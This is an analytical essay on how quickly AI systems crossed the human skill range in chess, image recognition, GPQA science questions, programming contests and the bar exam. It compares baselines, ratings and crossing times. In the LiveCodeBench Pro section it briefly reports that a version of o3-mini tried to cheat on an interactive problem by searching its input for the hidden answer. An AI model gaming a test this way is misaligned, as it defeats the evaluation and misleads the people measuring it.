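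The choice of tasks could bias the record in either direction. One commenter on Slate Star Codex suggested that people compare humans with computers only where both have a chance of winning. This would leave out tasks that machines mastered almost at once and make crossings look longer than they usually are. AI Impacts' list also leaves out tasks on which machines had not finished crossing the human range when it was compiled, which makes crossings look shorter. In 2015, Grace described translation and driving as moving gradually through the range of human skill.

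Progress was also slow in some areas outside games. Retinopathy systems spent twenty years near the level of specialists. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that text summarisation took 14 years just to go from beginner to average human level, although the task changed during that time from picking out existing sentences to writing new ones.

A better reason to doubt that games are representative is that progress in them depended heavily on computer hardware. A chess program looks ahead through moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with each step. With ten options at every turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces only steady gains in playing strength. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) finds that the ratings of the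 best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line from the mid-1960s to 2011, and attributes this to Moore's law.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that ten times as much computing power went with about 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. That growth alone corresponds to about 34 points a year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites similar relationships between ratings and training compute in Hex, Pentago and Connect Four.

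If hardware limited progress in chess, the decades it took partly reflect how fast computers improved. The gap between a beginner and the best human player is about 2,100 points. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, developers could have crossed it in about nine years if they had multiplied their computing power by ten every year. This calculation probably overstates the effect of hardware, since software was improving over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994-era computer.

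Grace gives another reason why general AI might cross faster, though she calls the estimates behind it problematic. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of roughly one-third, so a doubling would add about two standard deviations of intelligence, which she equates with around 300 chess points. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware. At those rates, crossing 2,100 points would take seven doublings for something that scaled like a brain, but 35 to 70 for a chess program.

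Part of the contrast between games and benchmarks comes from how people score them, since ratings don't produce the S-shaped curve described above. But scoring can't explain all of the slowness in games. If a test scored chess programs only by their results against one opponent of fixed strength, a program rated 400 points below the opponent would score about 9%, and one rated 400 points above would score about 91%. At 37.6 points a year, programs would still have taken 21 years to get from one score to the other.

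### The short crossing in image recognition

In the annual contest for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, a program had five guesses to assign each image to one of 1,000 categories. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the lower human baseline was 81%, the median accuracy of five untrained people who tried the task for the report. The upper baseline was 94.9%, from an annotator who had practised on a few hundred images. The best program scored 71.8% in 2010. AlexNet, a deep neural network, reached 84.7% in 2012, and a larger network reached 95.5% in 2015.

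The crossing was short largely because the two human scores were close together, about 1.5 units of log-odds apart. The best programs gained about 0.4 units a year between 2010 and 2015. At that average rate, the crossing would take about three and a half years, close to the three that AI Impacts reports. AlexNet cut the error rate sharply in 2012, from 26% to about 15%, but this brought programs only into the human range and not past the top of it.

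Neither baseline is very firm. The five untrained people were a mix of the researchers and their friends, had no time limit, and scored between 74% and 89%. If the lowest scorer were the baseline, the crossing would start in about 2011. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the trained annotator's error rate as average human performance. It starts the crossing in 2013, at about twice that rate, and ends it in 2017, at half that rate, for a crossing time of four years.

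The upper baseline is also a much less demanding standard than a world chess champion. Few people practise sorting images into ImageNet's categories, so nobody knows how well the most talented would do after years of training. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft found that most human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as dog breeds, or not knowing that a category existed. So the gap between untrained and trained people may come more from learning the categories than from seeing better.

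Even so, image recognition fits the narrow-range argument better than chess does. Image-recognition programs spent at least 14 years below the level of an untrained person, then took three more years to reach that of the trained annotator. The first complete chess program probably already played like a human beginner, and nearly all the progress up to 2006 was within the human range. Language-model benchmarks resemble ImageNet in that they score neural networks on a fixed set of questions. But the experts who set their upper baselines often have years of training, so the human range on those tests is more like the one in chess.

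## Graduate science questions

GPQA is a multiple-choice test whose upper human baseline comes from people with years of specialist training. In *Dataset Card for GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues describe it as 448 very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written and checked by experts in those subjects. The name stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. "Google-proof" means that the questions are supposed to be too hard for people from outside the field even when they can search the web. The team wanted them mainly for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

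AI developers soon began reporting GPQA scores for their new models, usually on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Human scores on Diamond and on the full set differ so much that how quickly models crossed the human range depends on which human scores one uses.

### The human scores

| Group | Full set | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the question's subject | 65% | 81.2% |
| Non-specialists with web access | 34% | 21.9% |
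| Experts recruited by OpenAI | – | 69.7% |

The first two groups worked for the team that built GPQA. Its experts had a PhD in the question's subject or were studying for one. Their score on the full set rises to 74% if we exclude wrong answers that they later recognised as clear mistakes. The non-specialists had similar training in a different subject and spent an average of over half an hour on each question. The full-set percentages cover every question the team collected, including some that it left out of the final 448. The Diamond figures come from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list of human baselines.

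OpenAI recruited its own experts in 2024 to compare with its o1 model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes them only as experts with PhDs and does not give their number or the time they had.

The lower baseline comes from highly educated people working outside their field, and the upper one from ordinary specialists rather than the world's best scientists, so the baselines do not span the range from the village idiot to Einstein. The two groups differ mostly in specialist knowledge.

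### How the selection of questions moved the human scores

Diamond includes questions that both expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-specialists did, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests AI models. A question also qualified if one of the two experts got it wrong through a clear mistake, which is why the experts scored 81.2% rather than 100%. If at least one of the two was right every time, that score means the other was wrong on about three questions in eight.

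Because the team used the same answers to choose the questions and to score the people, the selection itself widened the gap between the two groups' scores. Suppose each non-specialist has a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, and all the questions are equally hard. All three will fail on 29% of the questions, and exactly one will succeed on another 44%. These questions pass the filter, and the non-specialists' average score on them is only 20%. The average falls in this example because the filter removes the questions that two or three non-specialists answered correctly by chance, even though the remaining questions are no harder.

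Some of the fall from 34% to 21.9% probably reflects harder questions. A new group of non-specialists would probably score between the two figures on Diamond.

Selection raised the experts' score in the same way. It removed faulty questions, which justifies some of the increase, but it also removed sound questions that the experts happened to get wrong. The answers of OpenAI's recruits played no part in the selection, and their score of 69.7% lies between the original experts' scores on the two sets. We would expect roughly this from a new group, although the recruits may also have been less expert or less motivated. Models' answers played no part in the selection either, so 69.7% is probably the fairer figure to compare them with, but the recruitment and working conditions of the group that scored 81.2% are better documented.

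### Model scores from 2023 to 2026

In the benchmark's first results, GPT-4 scored 39% on the full set. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's report on its own models, lists GPT-4 at 35.7% on Diamond and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at 28.1%. The later Diamond scores in the table are for single attempts, without voting over several answers. The independent scores up to June 2024 are from Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a comparison of that model with its rivals, and the rest are from Vals AI.

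| Model | Date | Published score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 35.7% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 50.4% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.6% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 59.4% | 54% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 73.3% | – |
| o1 | Announced September 2024, released December | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| o3 | Announced December 2024, released April 2025 | 87.7% | 84.1% |
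| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 92% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | – | 95.5% |

OpenAI's models gained about 15 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then nearly 27 in the four months from GPT-4o to o1, one of its first reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released between those two models in June 2024, was already a third of the way from GPT-4o's score to o1's. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives its score as 59.4% and lists GPT-4o at 53.6%, three points above the figure that OpenAI published in September.

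Some of the jump could come from the S-shaped relationship between ability and score. Converting scores to log-odds, after removing the effect of guessing, corrects for this. Log-odds rose by about 1.3 units a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then rose by 1.8 units in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the announcement of o3, nearly three times as fast. If we use independent scores where they exist and date o3 by its release, the pace still roughly doubled. Progress on this test therefore did accelerate in late 2024.

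Some scientists who used the models noticed the same change. In a press report excerpted by the website Human Progress, the chemist Andrew White said that observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at supporting scientific work in the year and a half after GPT-4, and that the o1 models changed this. The best published score on Diamond's exam questions had risen by 24 points during that period, but this evidently did not make the models feel much more useful in research.

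### Crossing times

The crossing has no clear start on Diamond, because the non-specialists' 21.9% is below the 25% that random guessing would give. Even a model with no knowledge of science should pass that baseline if it answers in the right format. (Some weak models score less, because Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. One averaged 13%.)

GPT-4 is still a reasonable starting point. On 198 questions, a score from random guessing has a standard error of about three points. GPT-3.5's 28.1% is therefore hard to distinguish from luck, while GPT-4's 35.7% is more than three standard errors above chance. GPT-4 also beat the non-specialists on the full set, by 39% to 34%. The crossing times below run from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the release of the first model that passed each expert score.

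| Expert score | Question set | First model to pass it | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Full set | o1-preview | 18 months |
| 69.7% | Diamond, OpenAI's experts | o1-preview | 18 months |
| 74% | Full set, clear mistakes discounted | o1 | 21 months |
| 81.2% | Diamond, original experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 months |

Epoch AI dates the release of o1 to 17 December 2024 and o3 to 16 April 2025. OpenAI published scores for both models months before it released them. If the crossing is measured to the announcement instead of the release, the 74% row falls to 18 months and the 81.2% row falls to 21, with o3 now the first model in that row. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024), a news report from the day of the o3 announcement, notes that the company had not said when customers might get access.

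The last row also depends on who ran the test. Google reported 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch, about two weeks before o3 came out. Vals AI measured 80.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one correct answer short of passing the original experts. On Vals AI's figures, o3 would be the first model to pass them, after 25 months.

The rows for 65% and 74% compare people's scores on the full question set with models' scores on Diamond. This mistake is common. Artificial Analysis, for example, describes Diamond with the full-set scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-specialists. On the Diamond questions, the experts scored 81% and the non-specialists 22%. A reader who relied on the 65% figure would conclude that o1-preview had clearly beaten the original experts, when it scored eight points below them.

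OpenAI appears to have mixed the sets in a later announcement, which compares GPT-4's 39% with an "expert baseline of 70%". The 39% matches GPT-4's result on the full set, while the 70% matches the score of OpenAI's recruits on Diamond. This changes the comparison little, because GPT-4 scored only a few points lower on Diamond.

Voting over many answers can make the crossing earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 59.4% to 67.2% when Anthropic showed it five worked examples and took the most common of its 32 answers to each question. That score is above 65% and would end the crossing in June 2024, after 15 months, but it is still below both expert scores on Diamond.

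Even 24 months is much shorter than the decades machines took in chess and Go. It is also shorter than the three years they took in image recognition, although the gap between the human groups was no smaller on GPQA. Corrected for guessing, the two groups' full-set GPQA scores of 34% and 65% are about 2.1 log-odds units apart, compared with 1.5 for ImageNet. Log-odds on different tests are only roughly comparable, but a narrow human range does not seem to be the main reason models crossed it quickly on GPQA.

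### Physics, chemistry and biology

According to OpenAI's announcement, o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. This was true of the average over three subjects, but the gains in those subjects were far from equal. OpenAI's results include a breakdown for single attempts:

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain from GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 33.3 points |
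| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 24.5 points |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 7.6 points |

OpenAI's majority-vote percentages imply the number of questions in each subject. In biology, for example, the three models scored 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4%, which correspond to 12, 14 and 13 correct answers out of 19. Weighted by number of questions, physics accounted for 14.5 points of the 26.7-point overall gain, chemistry for 11.5 and biology for less than one.

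The biology score is based on only 19 questions, so a gain of 7.6 points is about one and a half questions. When each model's answer was chosen by a vote over 64 attempts, o1 got one fewer question right than o1-preview. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models were worse at biology than at the other two subjects.

The published scores do not establish that o1 had reached the level of a chemist with a PhD. If OpenAI's experts scored 69.7% in every subject, o1 beat them by 23 points in physics, roughly tied with them in biology and trailed them by five points in chemistry. It beat the original experts' 81.2% only in physics. The comparison with OpenAI's experts is rough because OpenAI did not break down their scores by subject, and the chemists may have found their questions harder than the physicists found theirs.

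In physics, o1-preview passed both Diamond expert scores in a single release, 18 months after GPT-4. Chemistry took longer, though the exact time is unknown. The o3 model scored 87.7%, or about 174 of the 198 questions. Even if it got all 105 physics and biology questions right, it must also have got at least 69 of the 93 chemistry questions right, or 74%, which is above the score of OpenAI's experts. By the same reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 91.7% overall in Vals AI's runs in November 2025, scored at least 82% in chemistry. Models therefore passed the original experts' average in chemistry between September 2024 and November 2025, up to 32 months after GPT-4.

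The expert score is also higher than any one expert would get on the whole test, because each of the original experts answered questions only in their own subject, while a model has to answer questions in all three subjects. A chemist who scored 81.2% on the chemistry questions and 21.9% on the rest, like the other non-specialists, would get about 50% overall. On the same assumptions, a physicist would get about 48%, and a biologist only 28% because there are so few biology questions. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o matched the chemist's overall score in the spring of 2024, about a year after GPT-4's release.

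"PhD level" can therefore refer to several achievements with different dates. By spring 2024, models could probably outscore any single specialist on the whole of Diamond. By September 2024, they had outscored OpenAI's specialists on average, with each person answering in their own field, but had outscored the original specialists only in physics. None of these results measures the other work that people with PhDs do. When OpenAI announced o1, it said the model was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, but not more capable in all respects.

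### Independent tests and faulty questions

Developers have an interest in publishing high scores. To check published scores, Epoch AI ran Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers. None of the differences was statistically significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but by no more than 2.8 points. Mistral's published score, which came from an outside tester that the company endorsed, was 2.7 points lower than Epoch AI's.

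The check would miss moderate exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors were two to about three points, so a published score had to be roughly four to six points too high before the difference counted as significant. GPT-5 was also the only OpenAI model in the sample, although o1 and o3 matter more for the crossing times.

Vals AI did test those two models and got scores about four points below OpenAI's. Its score for o1, 73.2%, is only about seven questions above the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's experts. That score is also just under 74%, so on Vals AI's figures that crossing would end a few weeks later, with o3-mini at 75.5%. Its score for o3 is still three points above that of the original experts.

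The discrepancy was larger for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. Anthropic reported 65%, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in how the two organisations ran the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Anthropic had found that GPQA scores varied a lot from run to run, and averaged its Claude 3 results over ten runs with the answer options in random order. Neither figure affects the crossing times, because o1-preview was already out.

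A model may have seen the questions during training, even if its score comes from an independent run. Rein and colleagues ask people not to post examples online for this reason, but the whole dataset is public. Epoch AI warns that earlier exposure to a benchmark's questions could inflate scores on any of the tests it runs.

Two studies suggest that between 3% and 4% of the Diamond questions are faulty. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), new expert validators marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for errors without using human experts. They searched the answers of 114 models for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with the answer key. This happens when the key is wrong and the stronger models answer correctly. They flagged 6 of 165 Diamond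 questions as possible errors. The method can't prove that a key is wrong, because questions that are ambiguous or too hard for even the best models can show a similar pattern.

Faults at this rate are too rare to explain the 11-point gap between the two expert scores on Diamond, but they matter a great deal for scores near the top of the scale. A model that answered every sound question correctly and lost all seven unreliable ones would score 96.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The original experts scored 81.2%, about 15 points below 96.5%, and models gained nearly all of those points within a year of o3's release. GPQA can no longer measure how much further ahead of the experts they have moved.

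## Competitive programming ratings

Programming contest ratings have no maximum, so they can track models further than GPQA can. Most of the evidence comes from Codeforces, a website that has run contests several times a week since 2010. Computers grade the answers, and about 170,000 active users provide a human comparison group.

### How Codeforces rates contestants

A typical Codeforces round lasts about two hours and has about five problems, according to *FAIR* (2025), a study of how language models are changing these contests. Each problem describes a task and limits the time and memory a solution may use. Contestants submit programs, which earn points only if they pass all of the site's hidden test cases. Solving a problem sooner earns more points, and wrong submissions lower the score. Strong contestants compete in Division 1, which is open only to people rated 1900 or higher.

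Ratings work as they do in chess. If contestants A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

The odds that one contestant finishes ahead of another depend only on the gap between their ratings, and every 400 points multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-rated contestant by ten. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a rating of 808 and o1-preview 1258. This 450-point gap makes the odds in favour of o1-preview 10^(450/400) to 1, or about 13 to 1, so it should finish ahead of GPT-4o in about 93% of contests.

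*CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rates a model by working out where it would have placed in a past contest and finding the rating for which the formula predicts that place. Suppose 100 people rated 1500 take part and the model comes tenth. Each person should then have about a 10% chance of beating it, which corresponds to a rating of about 1880.

One contest is not enough for a reliable rating. In Quan and colleagues' tests, most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the error to about 50 points. OpenAI used only 12 contests for o3, so if o3's results varied as much, the error in its rating would be roughly 90 to 140 points.

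Codeforces also rates problems. A contestant rated 2000 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2000 during a contest.

### From AlphaCode to o3

DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, placed in the top 54.3% of entrants on average, just below the median. It was a specialised system that wrote up to a million programs for each problem and submitted ten. General-purpose models were much weaker at first. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 listed a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile. The figures for the later systems come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

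| System | Date | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | February 2022 | – | About 46th |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 | Below 5th |
| AlphaCode 2 | December 2023 | – | 85th |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | Announced September 2024, released December | 1673 | 89th |
| o3 | Announced December 2024, released April 2025 | 2724 | 99.8th |

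OpenAI estimated that an early version of o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants in the world. It based the estimate on simulated contests in which the model chose its submissions from more than a thousand attempts at each problem.

OpenAI's models gained 416 rating points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then 1,916 in the seven months between GPT-4o's release and o3's announcement. At the earlier rate, the second gain would have taken more than five years. Chess programs, which gained an average of 37.6 points a year, would have needed about 51 years. A point may not represent the same amount of skill in programming as in chess, but both scales convert rating gaps into chances of winning in the same way. The S-shaped curve that makes steady progress look sudden on tests scored by percentage can't explain the difference in pace.

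Independent testers also found a large gap between GPT-4o and the early reasoning models. Quan and colleagues rated a later version of GPT-4o at 668 and o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, at 1578. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) rated GPT-4o at 592. Estimates for GPT-4o differ by more than 200 points, which is small compared with the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

### How long the crossing took

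This comparison uses the median active contestant as the lower baseline and the top 200 as the upper. The first general-purpose model to reach the median was o1-preview, in September 2024. The top 200 was reached by o3 three months later by announcement date, or seven months later by release date. These times are uncertain because model releases were far apart. Going by announcements, developers could have first been able to reach the median at any time between May and September 2024, and the top 200 at any time between September and December. The underlying progress from the median to the top 200 therefore took at most about seven months and could have taken almost no time.

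The crossing took longer if specialised systems are included. AlphaCode 2 was already well above the median in December 2023, and the original AlphaCode had come close to it almost two years earlier. Measured from the original AlphaCode to OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024, the crossing took nearly three years.

The comparison group is active contestants, who can all program and choose to do it competitively. Most people can't write a program and would solve none of the problems. Even a tiny model with 1.3 billion parameters succeeded in about 3% of its attempts at the easiest problems in Quan and colleagues' tests. Models had therefore passed the average person before GPT-4o, and probably before AlphaCode. The three-month figure measures only how long general-purpose models took to get from the middle of this self-selected group to near its top.

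### Percentiles and rating points

How wide the human range looks depends on whether we measure it in percentiles or rating points. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, OpenAI's models gained 450 rating points and rose 51 percentile points. From o1 to o3, they gained 1,051 rating points but rose only about 11 percentile points. Each percentile point corresponded to about 9 rating points in the earlier step and nearly 100 in the later one, because many contestants have ratings near the middle.

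How much of the human range models had crossed by September 2024 depends on whether progress is measured in percentiles or rating points. If we treat the distance from GPT-4o to o3 as the human range, o1-preview, released that month, was 57% of the way across in percentiles but only 23% in rating points.

Ratings also vary widely within the top 0.2% of contestants. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易), lists the winner of a November 2026 round with a rating of 3659. That is 935 points above o3, which would be expected to finish ahead of the winner about once in 220 contests. Zheng and colleagues' figures imply that the median contestant has a rating of roughly 1100, so o3 was less than two-thirds of the way from the median to the winner's rating, even though it had passed 99.8% of contestants. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that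 the best people were still much stronger. They solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while Zheng and colleagues found that a model rated 804 was ahead of about 29% of human contestants. Against the second group, o1-preview would rank about 35 percentile points above GPT-4o instead of 51.

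Rating points are better for comparing rates of progress, because a given gap always implies the same odds of winning. Percentiles are more useful for estimating how many people a model can outperform. By either measure, models improved very quickly in late 2024, but percentiles make it look as though there was little left to gain.

### The challenge from LiveCodeBench Pro

In June 2025, Zheng and colleagues, a team that included medallists from international programming contests, questioned reports that AI had overtaken elite programmers. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other leading contests as soon as the problems were released, before anyone had posted solutions online. Models had one attempt at each problem and could not search the web or run code.

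The team called problems rated up to 2000 easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 medium, and those above 3000 hard. The table shows solve rates for some of the models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
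| GPT-4.5 | 26.8% | 0% | 0% | 881 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

The best model, o4-mini-high, is OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini set to think for longer. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini when it could run code and make several attempts. By the rating formula, a contestant rated 2719 should beat one rated 2116 about 97% of the time.

Extra attempts explain much of this gap. At the medium thinking setting, o4-mini's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the remaining difference of nearly 400 points comes mostly from tools, which let a model compile its program, try it on examples and compare it with a slow but reliable solution. The thinking setting may also matter, since o4-mini scored 323 points higher at the high setting than at the medium one on a single attempt. If OpenAI used the high setting, tools would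 explain less of the difference.

The lower rating still put o4-mini-high at about the 98.5th percentile of human contestants, while the higher rating corresponds to about the 99.8th. Either would be well into the expert range, but the disputed gap in rating points is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

The score of zero on hard problems is about what the ratings predict. A person rated 2116 would have only a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and less on anything harder. Zheng and colleagues say that more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve these problems. OpenAI's own results for o3 include 22 problems rated above 3000. The model solved three of them when it could choose ten submissions from 1,162 attempts, but only about 1% of its individual attempts at the 22 problems succeeded. The zeros show that models were well below the very best people, but not that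 they were worse than most experts.

### Which problems models failed

Zheng and colleagues sorted problems by what makes them difficult:

- **Knowledge-heavy** problems require known techniques and often long, standard pieces of code.
- **Logic-heavy** problems require careful step-by-step derivation, as in much of combinatorics.
- **Observation-heavy** problems depend on a single insight, after which the program may be very short.

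Models did well on the knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems, but most were rated below 1500 on observation-heavy ones, such as those involving game theory. In one example, two players take turns repainting pairs of coloured cells. The program takes fewer than twenty lines, but the contestant first has to notice that the player with more cells of their own colour always wins, and that ties depend on a pattern that repeats every 34 cells.

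Models' ratings varied more between types of problem than people's did. The best model, o4-mini-high, performed above grandmaster level (a rating of 2400) in combinatorics, dynamic programming and problems that use a data structure called a segment tree. But it was rated only about 1500 on interactive problems, where a program has to exchange messages with the judge's program. A single overall rating therefore hides the fact that models had nearly crossed the human expert range on some types of problem when they had barely entered it on others.

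The team also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the people did, but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. In addition, 45 more of its submissions failed the examples in the problem statement, partly because it couldn't run its programs before submitting them. On one interactive problem, a version of the model tried to cheat by writing a program that looked for the hidden answer in its input.

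Raw success rates can misrepresent these strengths and weaknesses. Quan and colleagues had found that models struggled with dynamic programming, which was one of o4-mini-high's best areas in Zheng and colleagues' results. The models had improved in the meantime, but dynamic programming problems are also unusually hard, with an average rating of 2431 in LiveCodeBench Pro. Zheng and colleagues' ratings account for difficulty. For example, o4-mini-high solved 75% of two pointers problems and only 37% of segment tree problems, but its rating was 2495 for segment trees and 1923 for two pointers, the easier category.

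### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Models soon began to compete with the best human contestants. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals in September 2025, each team of three university students had one computer and five hours to solve 12 problems. The fourth-placed team, the last to win gold, solved nine. OpenAI's system solved all 12, which would have earned first place (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and an experimental model solved the hardest one, and that the models could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

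Much smaller models soon matched some of these results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) describes a model that uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time and also solved ten of the 12 problems. The model generated up to 1,000 solutions to each problem.

AI models took longer to cross the human range at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. In 2024, a specialised version of o1 placed in the 49th percentile under the normal submission limit. Two years later, a system from the chip company Nvidia beat the best human score. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the top contestant and the gold-medal cutoff of 361.12. It worked on the problems during the contest, before they became public,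 and had the same time and submission limits as the students. But it used up to 760 specialised chips, and the olympiad's organisers did not supervise the run.

Ficek and colleagues later repeated the test five times with a more general version of their method. Its scores averaged about 522 and ranged from 495 to 545.8, so at least one run scored slightly below the best student. By this measure, AI took about two years to go from the middle of an elite group of students to roughly the top.

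AI's clearest win over the world's best programmers came in July 2026, at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists a "Humanity Prevails Award" for anyone who won the contest and beat OpenAI's system, but nobody earned it. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* notes that OpenAI sponsored the event.

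If this win marks the top of the human range, general-purpose models took about 22 months to reach it from the level of the median Codeforces contestant. They went from the median to the top 200 in three to seven months, then took another 15 to 19 months to beat the best contestants. The comparison mixes two contest sites, and models may have been able to win before July 2026. But the longer second stage fits the rating scale, where the gap between the top 200 and the top few is large.

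Recent Codeforces ratings are less reliable than these results. *Solvita* (2026) reports ratings of 2700 to 2850 for three language models working alone, and at least 3000 when a system of AI agents helped them plan and check solutions. The paper says that the 12 test contests took place after the models' training data ended. But judging by their round numbers, 952 to 963, the contests were held between April and August 2024, so solutions had been online for well over a year when the paper appeared. Some of the models' success could therefore reflect memorised solutions.

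The human comparison group may also have changed. Codeforces banned AI tools during contests in September 2024, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the site can't check whether people comply. If enough contestants get useful help from AI, a model will need to perform better to earn the same rating. But the paper also finds that people who rely on AI without having the skill themselves tend to lose rating, which would limit this effect. In-person contests, such as the ICPC and IOI finals, can prevent most cheating.

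Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro have also risen. In Ficek and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, solved 83.8% of problems on a single attempt. In 2025, o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of the easy problems. The newer figure combines all difficulty levels, so it does not show how many hard problems GLM-5.2 solved.

A small test in November 2026 gives more direct evidence about very hard problems. 网易 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon attempted a problem from a five-day-old Codeforces round. Of the 519 contestants, only the winner, rated 3659, had solved it, almost 110 minutes into the contest. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5, both without internet access. The models had only this problem to work on, while the winner had seven. The testers checked the programs on their own computers and did not submit them to Codeforces.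 Both programs gave correct answers on thousands of small cases, but on large ones the testers could only confirm that the two programs agreed.

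## Professional exams

Some of the first widely reported expert-level scores by language models came from professional exams. A licensing exam is designed to keep out people who are not yet competent to practise, so passing it shows only minimum competence. Its percentiles compare candidates with each other, including the many who fail, so a model at the 90th percentile would not necessarily outscore 90% of the profession.

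### The bar exam

Most American states use the Uniform Bar Exam to decide who may practise law. It lasts 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. The 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points in total, the six essays are worth 120, and the two practical tasks, such as drafting a legal memo from a file of documents, are worth 80. Pass marks range from 260 to 273 depending on the state. Candidates have typically spent seven years in higher education, and about one in five fails at the first attempt.

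GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was not good enough. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz, in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), found that it trailed human candidates by about 17% on the multiple-choice part. They thought a model might pass that part within 18 months. It took about three. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, ran several generations of OpenAI's models on a full practice set of the multiple-choice questions, each of which has four options:

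| Model or group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT (early version) | 49.2% |
| Average student | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% |

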